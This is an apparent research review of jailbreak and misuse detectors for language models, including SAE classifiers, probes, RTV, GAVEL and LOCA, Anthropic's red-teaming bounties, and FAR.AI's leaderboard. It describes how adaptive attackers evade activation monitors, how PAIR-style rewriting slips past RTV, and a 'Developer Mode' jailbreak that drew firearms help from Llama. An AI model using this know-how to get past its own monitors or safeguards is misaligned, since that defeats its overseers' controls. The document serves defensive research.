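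SAE classifiers didn't help on average when training data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were wrong, either. In the most imbalanced datasets, 5% of the examples belonged to the smaller class, so the experiments provide little evidence about detecting one attack in a thousand prompts. A newer comparison, *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, found the same overall result for jailbreaks in four models.

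The main evidence for SAE features comes from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On a test set they had translated into several languages and encodings, the classifier using SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. On another test set, called "human", raw activations did slightly better in a run on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

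Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the Anthropic study used too weak a baseline. The study recorded the highest value that each feature, and each number in the raw activations, reached anywhere in the prompt. A feature's peak may mean that its concept appeared somewhere, but a raw number's peak has no such interpretation. On 19.6% of tasks in their own tests, SAE classifiers that used peak values beat ordinary probes limited to the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to emphasise. They didn't have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check whether a weak baseline explains the study's result.

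Bricken and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by using a rule that people can read. A decision tree is a short series of yes-no questions, here about whether particular features are active, so a person can follow it. Trees built from SAE features did better than trees built from raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from many features. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce closed the gap. To the researchers' surprise, this leftover part alone worked about as well as either the features or the full activations.

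Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what the DeepMind result shows about SAEs. He expects that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not help a classifier generalise. He thinks the experiment tests the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts.

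If Marks is right, a better SAE would not solve the problem, which makes the result worse for concept-based detection. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the features' names to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this on three tasks, using a language model to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks, much less than the classifiers had lost when applied to that data.

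None of these experiments tested concepts that a detector learns from labelled examples, such as GAVEL's elements, which had mixed results against a classifier trained directly on misuse. The evidence against using SAE features is therefore stronger than the evidence against using named concepts in general.

### Why better mitigation doesn't imply better detection

SAE features have outperformed raw activations at making models refuse jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, describes a method called CC-Delta. The researchers trained it on harmful requests inside five jailbreak templates, then tested it on those templates and seven other attacks, six of which rewrite the request instead of surrounding it with text.

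The closest competitor to CC-Delta takes the average difference between a model's activations on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak attempts, and adds it to the activations while the model answers. CC-Delta computes the difference in sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and applies it only to selected features. The researchers scored the answers for harmfulness and measured usefulness by general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. CC-Delta offered a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on all four models, including on attacks absent from training.

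Once the operator has chosen the features and the strength of the change, CC-Delta amounts to adding one fixed vector *v* to every activation vector *h* at the chosen layer:

new activations = *h* + *v*

The method applies the same vector to jailbreak attempts and harmless requests. It doesn't classify prompts, so it has no false positive rate, but answers to harmless requests may be slightly worse. Across the models, instruction-following declined roughly in proportion to the gain in safety.

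The features would also be a poor basis for a detector, because CC-Delta selects them without using any harmless requests. They could include a feature that responds to any role-play. Adjusting that feature might do little damage to a harmless story, but a detector that relied on it would flag the story.

The dense methods also differ. In the detection experiments, SAE features performed worse than probes trained to separate two groups of prompts. CC-Delta's closest competitor uses a simple average difference to change the model's behaviour. The two results don't conflict, because one representation can be better for separating prompts and another for changing answers.

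### New attacks and new languages

The DeepMind probe's near-perfect score on two new jailbreaks may overstate how well it would handle a new kind of attack. Many of the jailbreaks Smith and colleagues considered were variations on role-play, so the new ones may have resembled those in training. Transfer can be uneven. JBShield, for example, did well on most unfamiliar kinds of attack but failed on Puzzler's indirect wording.

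Named features can also fail when the language changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64. The feature mostly detected the English phrase rather than the idea its label described. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French.

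Anthropic's result on translated prompts suggests the opposite. Its classifier could use many features, so perhaps only some of them had to work in each language. GAVEL, which learned its elements from English texts, also detected most misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. Whether a detector still works for a concept after translation seems to depend on the concept and how the detector learned it, so an operator would have to test each concept in each language.

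A text classifier can instead learn from translated examples. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, built a detector called MLJailDe from 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreak attempts in 11 languages. They started with English prompts, had a language model translate each one several times, and translated the results back to check that the meaning was preserved. They also checked that the translated jailbreaks still worked, because training on ones that didn't would teach the detector to flag harmless text.

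MLJailDe represents each prompt as a vector. Training pulls together the vectors of jailbreak attempts with similar intent, whatever their language, and pushes them away from those of harmless prompts. It also gives more weight to jailbreak attempts in languages with few examples. Jiang and colleagues report an F1 score of 98.5% and an average of 97.1% on languages absent from training.

A detector with these scores could still raise many false alarms. If the test on new languages had the same mix of prompts as the whole dataset, an F1 score of 97.1% would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3.3%. At one attack per thousand prompts, that would mean about 3,300 false alarms for every 100 attacks. A detector that works in a new language may also fail on a new kind of attack, which requires a separate test.

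### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 274 false alarms for every attack caught, the *LLMSymGuard* rule would be worth using only if missing an attack were at least 274 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt. This might be true of requests for help with a biological weapon, but hardly of requests for an offensive joke.

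Anthropic made this trade-off openly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. As a safety margin, it set its cybersecurity classifiers to block an unusually wide range of probably harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a prompt that only slightly misleads the classifier will usually get a response to a request within the margin, such as help with routine defensive work.

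Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it considered this a minor jailbreak. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1.

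Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no false positive rate. The 99% figure applies to one technique the developers already knew, so it is not a true positive rate for jailbreaks in general. Techzine, a technology news site, wrote that the wider margin includes clearly benign uses and makes user frustration "pretty much guaranteed".

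Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. A programmer whose request triggers the classifier sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. For many everyday tasks this makes little difference, so a higher false positive rate is easier to accept.

The loss was greater in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's release for everyone by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

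Anthropic doesn't say how many requests it diverted before the change, so the number it still diverts is unknown. The company checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but didn't publish a detection rate. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

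## Detection when the attacker adapts

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier after researchers found a way past it. Attackers can adapt too, by changing their prompts until one gets past the detector. The main tests of JBShield and GAVEL don't measure this because they used stored attacks that weren't written to evade the detector.

### Why stored attacks overstate robustness

In a test on stored attacks, each attack gets one try, but a real attacker can try again. Anthropic's linear probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on stored exchanges. If each new prompt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 13% for 10 prompts, 51% for 50 and 76% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed sooner, while one who keeps making the same mistake might never succeed. The operator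 might also notice a series of flagged prompts and suspend the account.

Stored attacks also can't exploit weaknesses specific to a new detector, because their writers didn't know about it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple adaptive attacks got past leading models from several companies, and concludes that tests without adaptation systematically overestimate robustness. On Llama-3-8B, the paper's own adaptive attacks on JBShield had an average success rate of 46.2%, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 0%.

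That 0% also came from an attack designed to evade JBShield. An adaptive test can therefore prove that a detector is weak but not that it is strong, because a different attacker might succeed.

Many tests also use single prompts. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic criticised this practice in a November 2026 paper and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model may respond appropriately at first but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

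### What an adaptive evaluation has to state

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and on what counts as success. The attacker may know anything from nothing about the detector to its exact formula, calibration data and threshold. Access is separate from knowledge. For example, a customer of a commercial chatbot may have read a paper about its detector but can see only the chatbot's answers.

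Researchers can measure the attacker's budget in queries, hours, computation or money. A detector is much weaker if attackers succeed on 5% of requests after ten tries per request than if they need 10,000 tries per request to reach the same rate.

Success can mean getting past the detector or obtaining useful help, and an attacker can achieve the first without much of the second. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions written in the format of each of two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who used the first jailbreak would get answers only as accurate as those of a much less capable model.

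Derya and Sunar's average of 46.2% seems to leave out the requests for which their software found no candidate prompt to test. Counting all 500 requests would lower the average to about 43%.

### How Representation Trajectory Verification works

Derya and Sunar propose a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures one concept, refusal, at several places in the model and checks whether the measurements form a familiar pattern.

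RTV first finds a refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, by taking the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts. For a new prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations of the last five tokens at each of these layers. Derya and Sunar call the resulting 15 numbers the prompt's fingerprint.

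In their data, harmful prompts had strongly negative similarities throughout, while harmless prompts had mildly positive ones at the first two layers. The prompts that had defeated JBShield were close to zero at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful side by layer 32. Neither the ordinary harmful prompts nor the harmless ones showed this pattern, and a detector that uses only one layer could miss it.

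To measure how unusual a fingerprint is, RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*x*) = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* is the fingerprint of prompt *x*, and *μ* is the average fingerprint of a group of known prompts. Σ is the covariance matrix of the group's fingerprints, which shows how much each number in the fingerprint varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose a fingerprint had only two numbers, one from each of two layers. In the known group, each number has a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The table compares two invented prompts.

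| First number, compared with the average | Second number, compared with the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 above | 0.1 above | 1.03 |
| 0.1 above | 0.1 below | 4.47 |

The individual numbers are equally ordinary in both rows, but the combination in the second row is rare, so its distance is more than four times as large. To produce a normal fingerprint, an attacker has to match the usual relations between layers and tokens as well as the individual values.

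RTV computes one distance to the harmless group and another to the harmful group, and uses the smaller as its score:

score = min(*d*(harmless), *d*(harmful))

RTV flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, which Derya and Sunar set so that about 5% of the calibration prompts would be flagged. A plain request for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords should resemble other harmful requests, so RTV should let it through for the model to refuse. The same request inside a jailbreak should resemble neither plain harmful requests nor harmless ones, so RTV should flag it.

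The researchers calibrated RTV on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has 120 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts, so they used shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls an uncertain estimate towards a simpler matrix. With only 20 prompts per group, RTV still detected at least 97% of the prompts that had been a problem for JBShield.

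### RTV on stored and adaptive attacks

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 100 harmless prompts, 100 harmful ones and 164 prompts from their attacks on JBShield. The AUROC was 0.99. RTV detected all 164 attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and 133 of them (81%) at 1%.

These attacks targeted JBShield, so for RTV they were stored attacks. A false positive rate of 5% would also be far too high for most services. If the rate is measured over both groups of ordinary prompts, 1% is only two of the 200 prompts, and the test is too small to show how RTV would perform at 0.1%.

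The researchers also ran both detectors on nine sets of standard jailbreaks, with 50 prompts in each. The table gives the share detected.

| Attack set | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewritten by a language model) | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN (templates) | 97% | 72% |
| GCG (optimised by software) | 98% | 88% |
| IJP (shared online by users) | 91% | 96% |
| Average of the other five sets | 98% | 100% |
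| Average of all nine sets | 95% | 90% |
| Attacks aimed at JBShield | About 0% | 100% |

JBShield had 30 examples of each kind of jailbreak for calibration, while RTV had none. Still, an operator who looked only at the nine standard sets would choose JBShield. The last row favors RTV, but the comparison is hardly neutral because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying these attacks.

They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprint, calibration statistics and threshold. The better of two attacks obtained harmful help on 7 of 100 requests (95% confidence interval about 3% to 14%), and the other on 4. The better attack used 13 times as many search steps per request as the attack on JBShield.

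Derya and Sunar attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. Weakening the model's refusal tends to make the fingerprint look less like a harmless prompt's. Their attacks overcame the model's refusal about 95% of the time, so RTV stopped most of the attacks that failed.

The limit on the attacker's budget may also have helped. The software stopped each attempt after 600 steps, and the average attempt with the better attack used 515, so most attempts reached the limit. Derya and Sunar point out that successful attempts needed only 181 steps on average, which suggests that allowing more steps would add few successes. But that average includes only attempts that succeeded within the limit, and there were only seven of them.

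The 7% also depends on a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. An operator who raised the threshold to get fewer false alarms would make RTV easier to evade. RTV also missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, even though they weren't written to evade it. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR produces natural-sounding text whose activations are close to those of harmless prompts. They don't report how many of the missed prompts would have obtained harmful help, but an attacker who rewrites requests the way PAIR does might do better than 7%.

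All these results come from one model, and RTV's designers also designed the attacks on it. Researchers have evaded other activation monitors, including opaque ones. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand attackers who can manipulate the model's internal vectors directly instead of writing text.

### People against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tests its classifiers by red-teaming, which means having people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. In the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that obtains detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a domain. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many separate steps to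 make a weapon.

The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

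One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this error. This test used the prototype classifiers that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show that a usable system would be equally robust.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems that refuse far fewer requests. The participants had eight questions, and software graded each answer by counting the expected points it contained. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the points an unguarded model would get.

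| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

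Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, the cascade with a linear probe. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover and did not yield answers to all eight questions at the required level. Four attacks on the oldest system yielded answers to all eight at that level, after an average of 27 hours, and one attack on the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours.

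### What the counts show

The intervals in the table assume that the number of vulnerabilities found follows a Poisson distribution, with every query having the same small, independent chance of exposing one. If the newest system had an average of 5.57 vulnerabilities per 198,000 queries, red-teamers would find one or none only 2.5% of the time, so the upper end of its interval is 5.57 / 198 = 0.028 per thousand. At the lower end, they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time.

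The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap between 0.010 and 0.028, so both counts are compatible with a single rate, such as 0.015. The difference between 13 vulnerabilities and one is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it looks, although the overlap doesn't prove that the two systems are equally robust.

A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. The newest system received 22% of the queries sent to these two systems. If both had the same rate of vulnerabilities per query, the newest would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The upper end of its interval would have fallen to 0.010, the lower end of the oldest system's interval, if it had had one vulnerability in about 560,000 queries instead of 198,000.

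The evidence is somewhat stronger for judging the answer together with the prompt, as all three newer systems do. Those three had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, less than half the rate of the oldest system. If all four systems had the same rate, there would be about a 4.5% chance of the oldest having at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities. The counts provide almost no evidence that adding the linear probe made the cascade more robust.

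The true uncertainty is probably larger, because queries aren't independent. People develop an attack over many queries, and one discovery can lead to another. The newest system also received an average of 114 queries per hour of estimated effort, about two a minute, so many may have been small variations on earlier ones.

The results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got all eight questions answered when the cascade of two text classifiers was in place. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

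### Comparing tests with different attackers

Even Anthropic's own tests differ in more than the classifiers. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the newest protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Opus 4 made little difference, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They also changed the questions and the payments when they tested the first cascade, which could have affected how hard people tried and how difficult it was to succeed.

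RTV's 7% and Anthropic's 0.005 per thousand queries can't be compared. The first is the share of requests on which software with full knowledge of the detector obtained help. The second is the number of broad attacks, each of which had to work on at least six questions, per thousand queries that people sent while searching for them.

Researchers can make a fairer comparison by testing every detector against the same kind of attacker, with the same budget and the same definition of success. The prompts may still differ, since an adaptive attacker writes new ones for each detector. Derya and Sunar did part of this by limiting the attacks on both JBShield and RTV to 600 steps per request.

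FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four commercial models under identical conditions in July 2026. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts had guided, and ran them all against each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

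| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This comparison can rank the four products, but it can't measure how much their detectors contributed, because it tests each model's refusals and any detectors together. It is also not fully adaptive, since the attacks come from a fixed stock of known techniques. FAR.AI describes it as a floor. Failing shows that a model is vulnerable to methods that other companies already defend against, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

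None of these tests uses the same adaptive attacker against both a concept-based detector and an opaque classifier, so they can't show which kind is harder to evade.

### A draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks

A success rate counts every jailbreak equally, whether the help it produces is minor or serious. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the reported jailbreaks are, and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks, so this is the view of one side in the dispute.

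In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Measure | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools or models | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
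| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two measures describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two how likely people are to find and use it. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak with a score of 0 still needs attention, but developers' ordinary policies and security ratings should cover it.

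Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026, with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores set a minimum level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they cannot lower it.

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, the attack that Amazon's researchers reported on Fable 5 would score low, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

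A shared severity scale could make adaptive evaluations more informative. Two detectors might each miss 7% of attacks, but one might miss only minor cyber jailbreaks while the other misses critical ones. However, a detector's record could improve from one year to the next only because public tools had caught up with the model it protects, so an evaluator comparing results over time would have to rate the old jailbreaks again.

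The Forum's scale also doesn't cover the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions in Anthropic's red-teaming. It is a first version, open for comments until December 21, 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime.

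## What a readable verdict is worth

If two detectors were equally hard to evade, an operator might still prefer the one whose verdicts people can understand. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue for GAVEL partly for this reason, calling its rules transparent and auditable. Such arguments combine three claims: that a person can read the rule, that the named concepts caused the verdict, and that the explanation helps someone correct an error. One of these can be true of a detector even if the others are not.

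### A test for each claim

To test whether people can read a rule, researchers could give them the rule and its predicates' values and ask for the verdict. Most people would probably pass this test with GAVEL's rule for tax authority scams, which requires a threat and the topic of taxation. They could also apply *LLMSymGuard*'s best rule, which counts active features, but that wouldn't tell them what kind of prompt it blocks.

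An explanation is faithful if the concepts it names caused the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing only one concept and checking whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. With a symbolic rule, the only doubtful step is from the text to the predicates. If a classifier for threats fires on any mention of a deadline, the explanation "threat and taxation" correctly reports the classifier's output but misdescribes the text.

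Some detectors produce the explanation separately from the verdict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, which labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words that justify the label. One classifier chooses the label and another chooses the words. They share an encoder, but the highlighted words may not be the ones that determined the label. A common check is to mask those words and see whether the first classifier does worse. Islam and Surdeanu report that LEG's explanations passed their faithfulness evaluation, and that earlier explainable guardrails had no such evaluation.

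Written rationales have a similar weakness. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues that a guard model has effectively decided before it starts to reason, so the rationale justifies the answer instead of producing it. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) checks whether the rationales of image guard models match the image and identify the right kind of harm. This can expose failures that accuracy scores miss, such as when a model correctly flags an image but cites a weapon that isn't in it.

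Testing the third claim requires an experiment with people. Reviewers would examine correct and incorrect verdicts, some with explanations and some without, and researchers would compare how many errors the reviewers found with and without explanations. The researchers would then test the corrected detectors on new prompts to see whether the explanations also led to better repairs.

### One false alarm in two detectors

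Suppose a bank employee asks a chatbot to write a leaflet about fraud. The draft contains the sentence "Never reply with your password", and both GAVEL and a linear probe flag it.

GAVEL shows that its phishing rule fired because it detected Create Content, and Provide/Give at the words "reply with your password". The operator can guess that the classifier did not account for the word "never".

The probe returns a score of 0.91. If it scores every token, as Anthropic's probe does, the operator can see that the score rose at the same words. As with any detector, the operator can also replace "password" with "receipt", or delete "never", and see how the score changes. But the score doesn't show whether the probe responded to an instruction, to the subject of passwords or to the typical phrasing of fraud, so the operator has to find out by trial and error.

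Correcting the mistake takes similar work in both cases. The probe's operator could add fraud warnings to the harmless training examples and retrain the probe. GAVEL's operator could retrain its classifier with examples of warnings that don't count as Provide/Give. The explanation helps by suggesting which examples to add. Raising the probe's threshold would be quicker, but the probe would then miss more attacks of every kind.

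GAVEL's operator might instead add "AND NOT warning the reader" to the rule. This would require a new element and create a loophole, because many fraudulent messages pretend to be security warnings.

The readable rule has a clearer advantage over the probe when the rule is wrong, as when a home address in a CV triggers the phishing rule. The operator can edit one line of the rule, which isn't possible with the probe, and immediately rerun the rule on stored conversations.

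### When a concept's name doesn't fit

GAVEL's operators choose their concepts before training, but detectors based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need names for features that already exist. Another language model often supplies these names. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) named 32,768 concepts this way. For each concept, software collected the texts on which it was most active, and a language model described what those texts had in common. A second model then used the description to predict the concept's activity on new text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity measures how well the description fits.

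A feature's name can fit its strongest activations but few of the others. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. Its 20 strongest activations all come from texts about fraud, but only 300 of the 1,000 do. A model that sees the top 20 will call the feature "fraud", and the name will be wrong for 70% of the tokens. The prediction test can reveal this error only if the new texts include some on which the feature is weakly active. Weak activations matter in a detector because a predicate becomes true whenever the feature passes a threshold, which may be far below the feature's peak activation.

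People can also misname a concept they chose themselves. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) asked whether detectors that supposedly measure harmfulness actually measure the model's plan to refuse. If they do, a jailbreak that weakens the plan will also lower the detectors' scores.

The researchers compared 38 activation-based detectors on 15 models, using prompts that some models refused and others answered. For two models A and B, they took only the prompts on which the models disagreed and calculated

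Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's refusals, and π(B) is the same for B. If both detectors responded only to the text and ranked the prompts identically, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, since the refusals are reversed, and Π would be 0. If each detector predicted its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, Π would be 0.4. As a reference, the probability that a model would begin its answer with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another.

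Detectors that read the last token of the request were largely independent of the model's refusals, so "harmfulness" was a reasonable name for what they detected. But they performed poorly on rewritten prompts. In all 15 models, a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs ranked prompts by harm better than the original Latent Guard, the detector proposed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

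Reading the last token before the answer worked better. It caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false positive rate. However, part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' search for standard phrases had missed. The readings tracked each model's decision to refuse, so this detector's name described what it measured less accurately than the weaker detector's name did.

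### Restoring a refusal with LOCA

Kumar and Ahuja test explanations by intervention. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for a small set of activation changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak too. Each change moves one token's activation along one SAE feature's direction, so people can look up the feature's name.

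LOCA matches each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request. If their activation vectors are *h*(jailbreak) and *h*(original), and *v* is a feature direction of length 1, the change is

new *h* = *h*(jailbreak) + [*v* · *h*(original) − *v* · *h*(jailbreak)] *v*

Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *h*(jailbreak) = (1, 3) and *h*(original) = (4, 3). The dot product with *v* is 3.0 for the jailbreak and 4.8 for the original, a difference of 1.8. LOCA adds 1.8*v* to the jailbreak's vector, which gives (2.08, 4.44). The new vector matches the original along *v* and the jailbreak in every direction perpendicular to *v*.

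LOCA estimates how far each possible change would move the probabilities of the first output token towards those for the refused request. It makes the most promising change, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

The test prompts came from a collection of 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed six to eight changes on average, in the early layers. It needed about nine on Gemma 3 27B, ten on Qwen3 8B and twelve on Gemma 2 2B, all at later layers than on Llama. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, often failed even after 20 changes. Treating tokens separately and recalculating after each change both improved the results.

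In one example, a prompt that told Llama to enter a "Developer Mode" got it to help with acquiring illegal firearms. Strengthening a feature at layer 11 that responds to harmful requests, and weakening another that responds to requests for computer code, restored the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed the model's recognition of harm and made the request seem like ordinary programming.

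The explanation at layer 3 was much less clear. LOCA's five changes there were together enough to restore the refusal, but the names of the features involved didn't explain why. The first change involved a feature with no recognisable pattern, and two others involved a feature for full stops in texts about chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely, yet the model then refused.

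LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched the jailbreak's tokens with random tokens from the original request. They suspect that most tokens in that request carry a similar safety signal. If so, some of the changes may push the model towards refusal in general instead of undoing what the particular jailbreak did. Making the same changes on a harmless prompt would help to tell which. If the model refused that prompt too, we would learn little about the jailbreak from the changes.

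LOCA also measures success by the first output token. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word, so the method had almost no signal to use. LOCA still did better than the other two methods in a separate check of complete answers to 50 Llama prompts.

These explanations all address why the model complied, not why a detector flagged a prompt. To adapt the method to a detector that reads activations, researchers could look for the smallest set of changes that brings the detector's score below the threshold.

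### Tracing paths with attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, each node is a feature, and each connection has a weight that estimates how strongly one feature affects the next as a model processes a prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built graphs of Llama 2 7B processing 30 pairs of prompts, with one graph for the harmless prompt and one for the attack in each pair.

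The weight of a path through the graph is the product of the weights along it. To measure "path rerouting", the researchers calculated

rerouting = |weight under attack − weight on the harmless prompt| / weight on the harmless prompt

For a path with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.40. If the attack reduces the second weight to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08 and the rerouting is 0.8. The researchers averaged this value over the 20 strongest paths.

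Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting correlated with success at 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Neither the number of suppressed safety features nor the number of newly active features correlated significantly with success. Among 11 attacks that moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one, a rerouting threshold of 0.8 perfectly separated the successes from the failures, but Wagle and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results.

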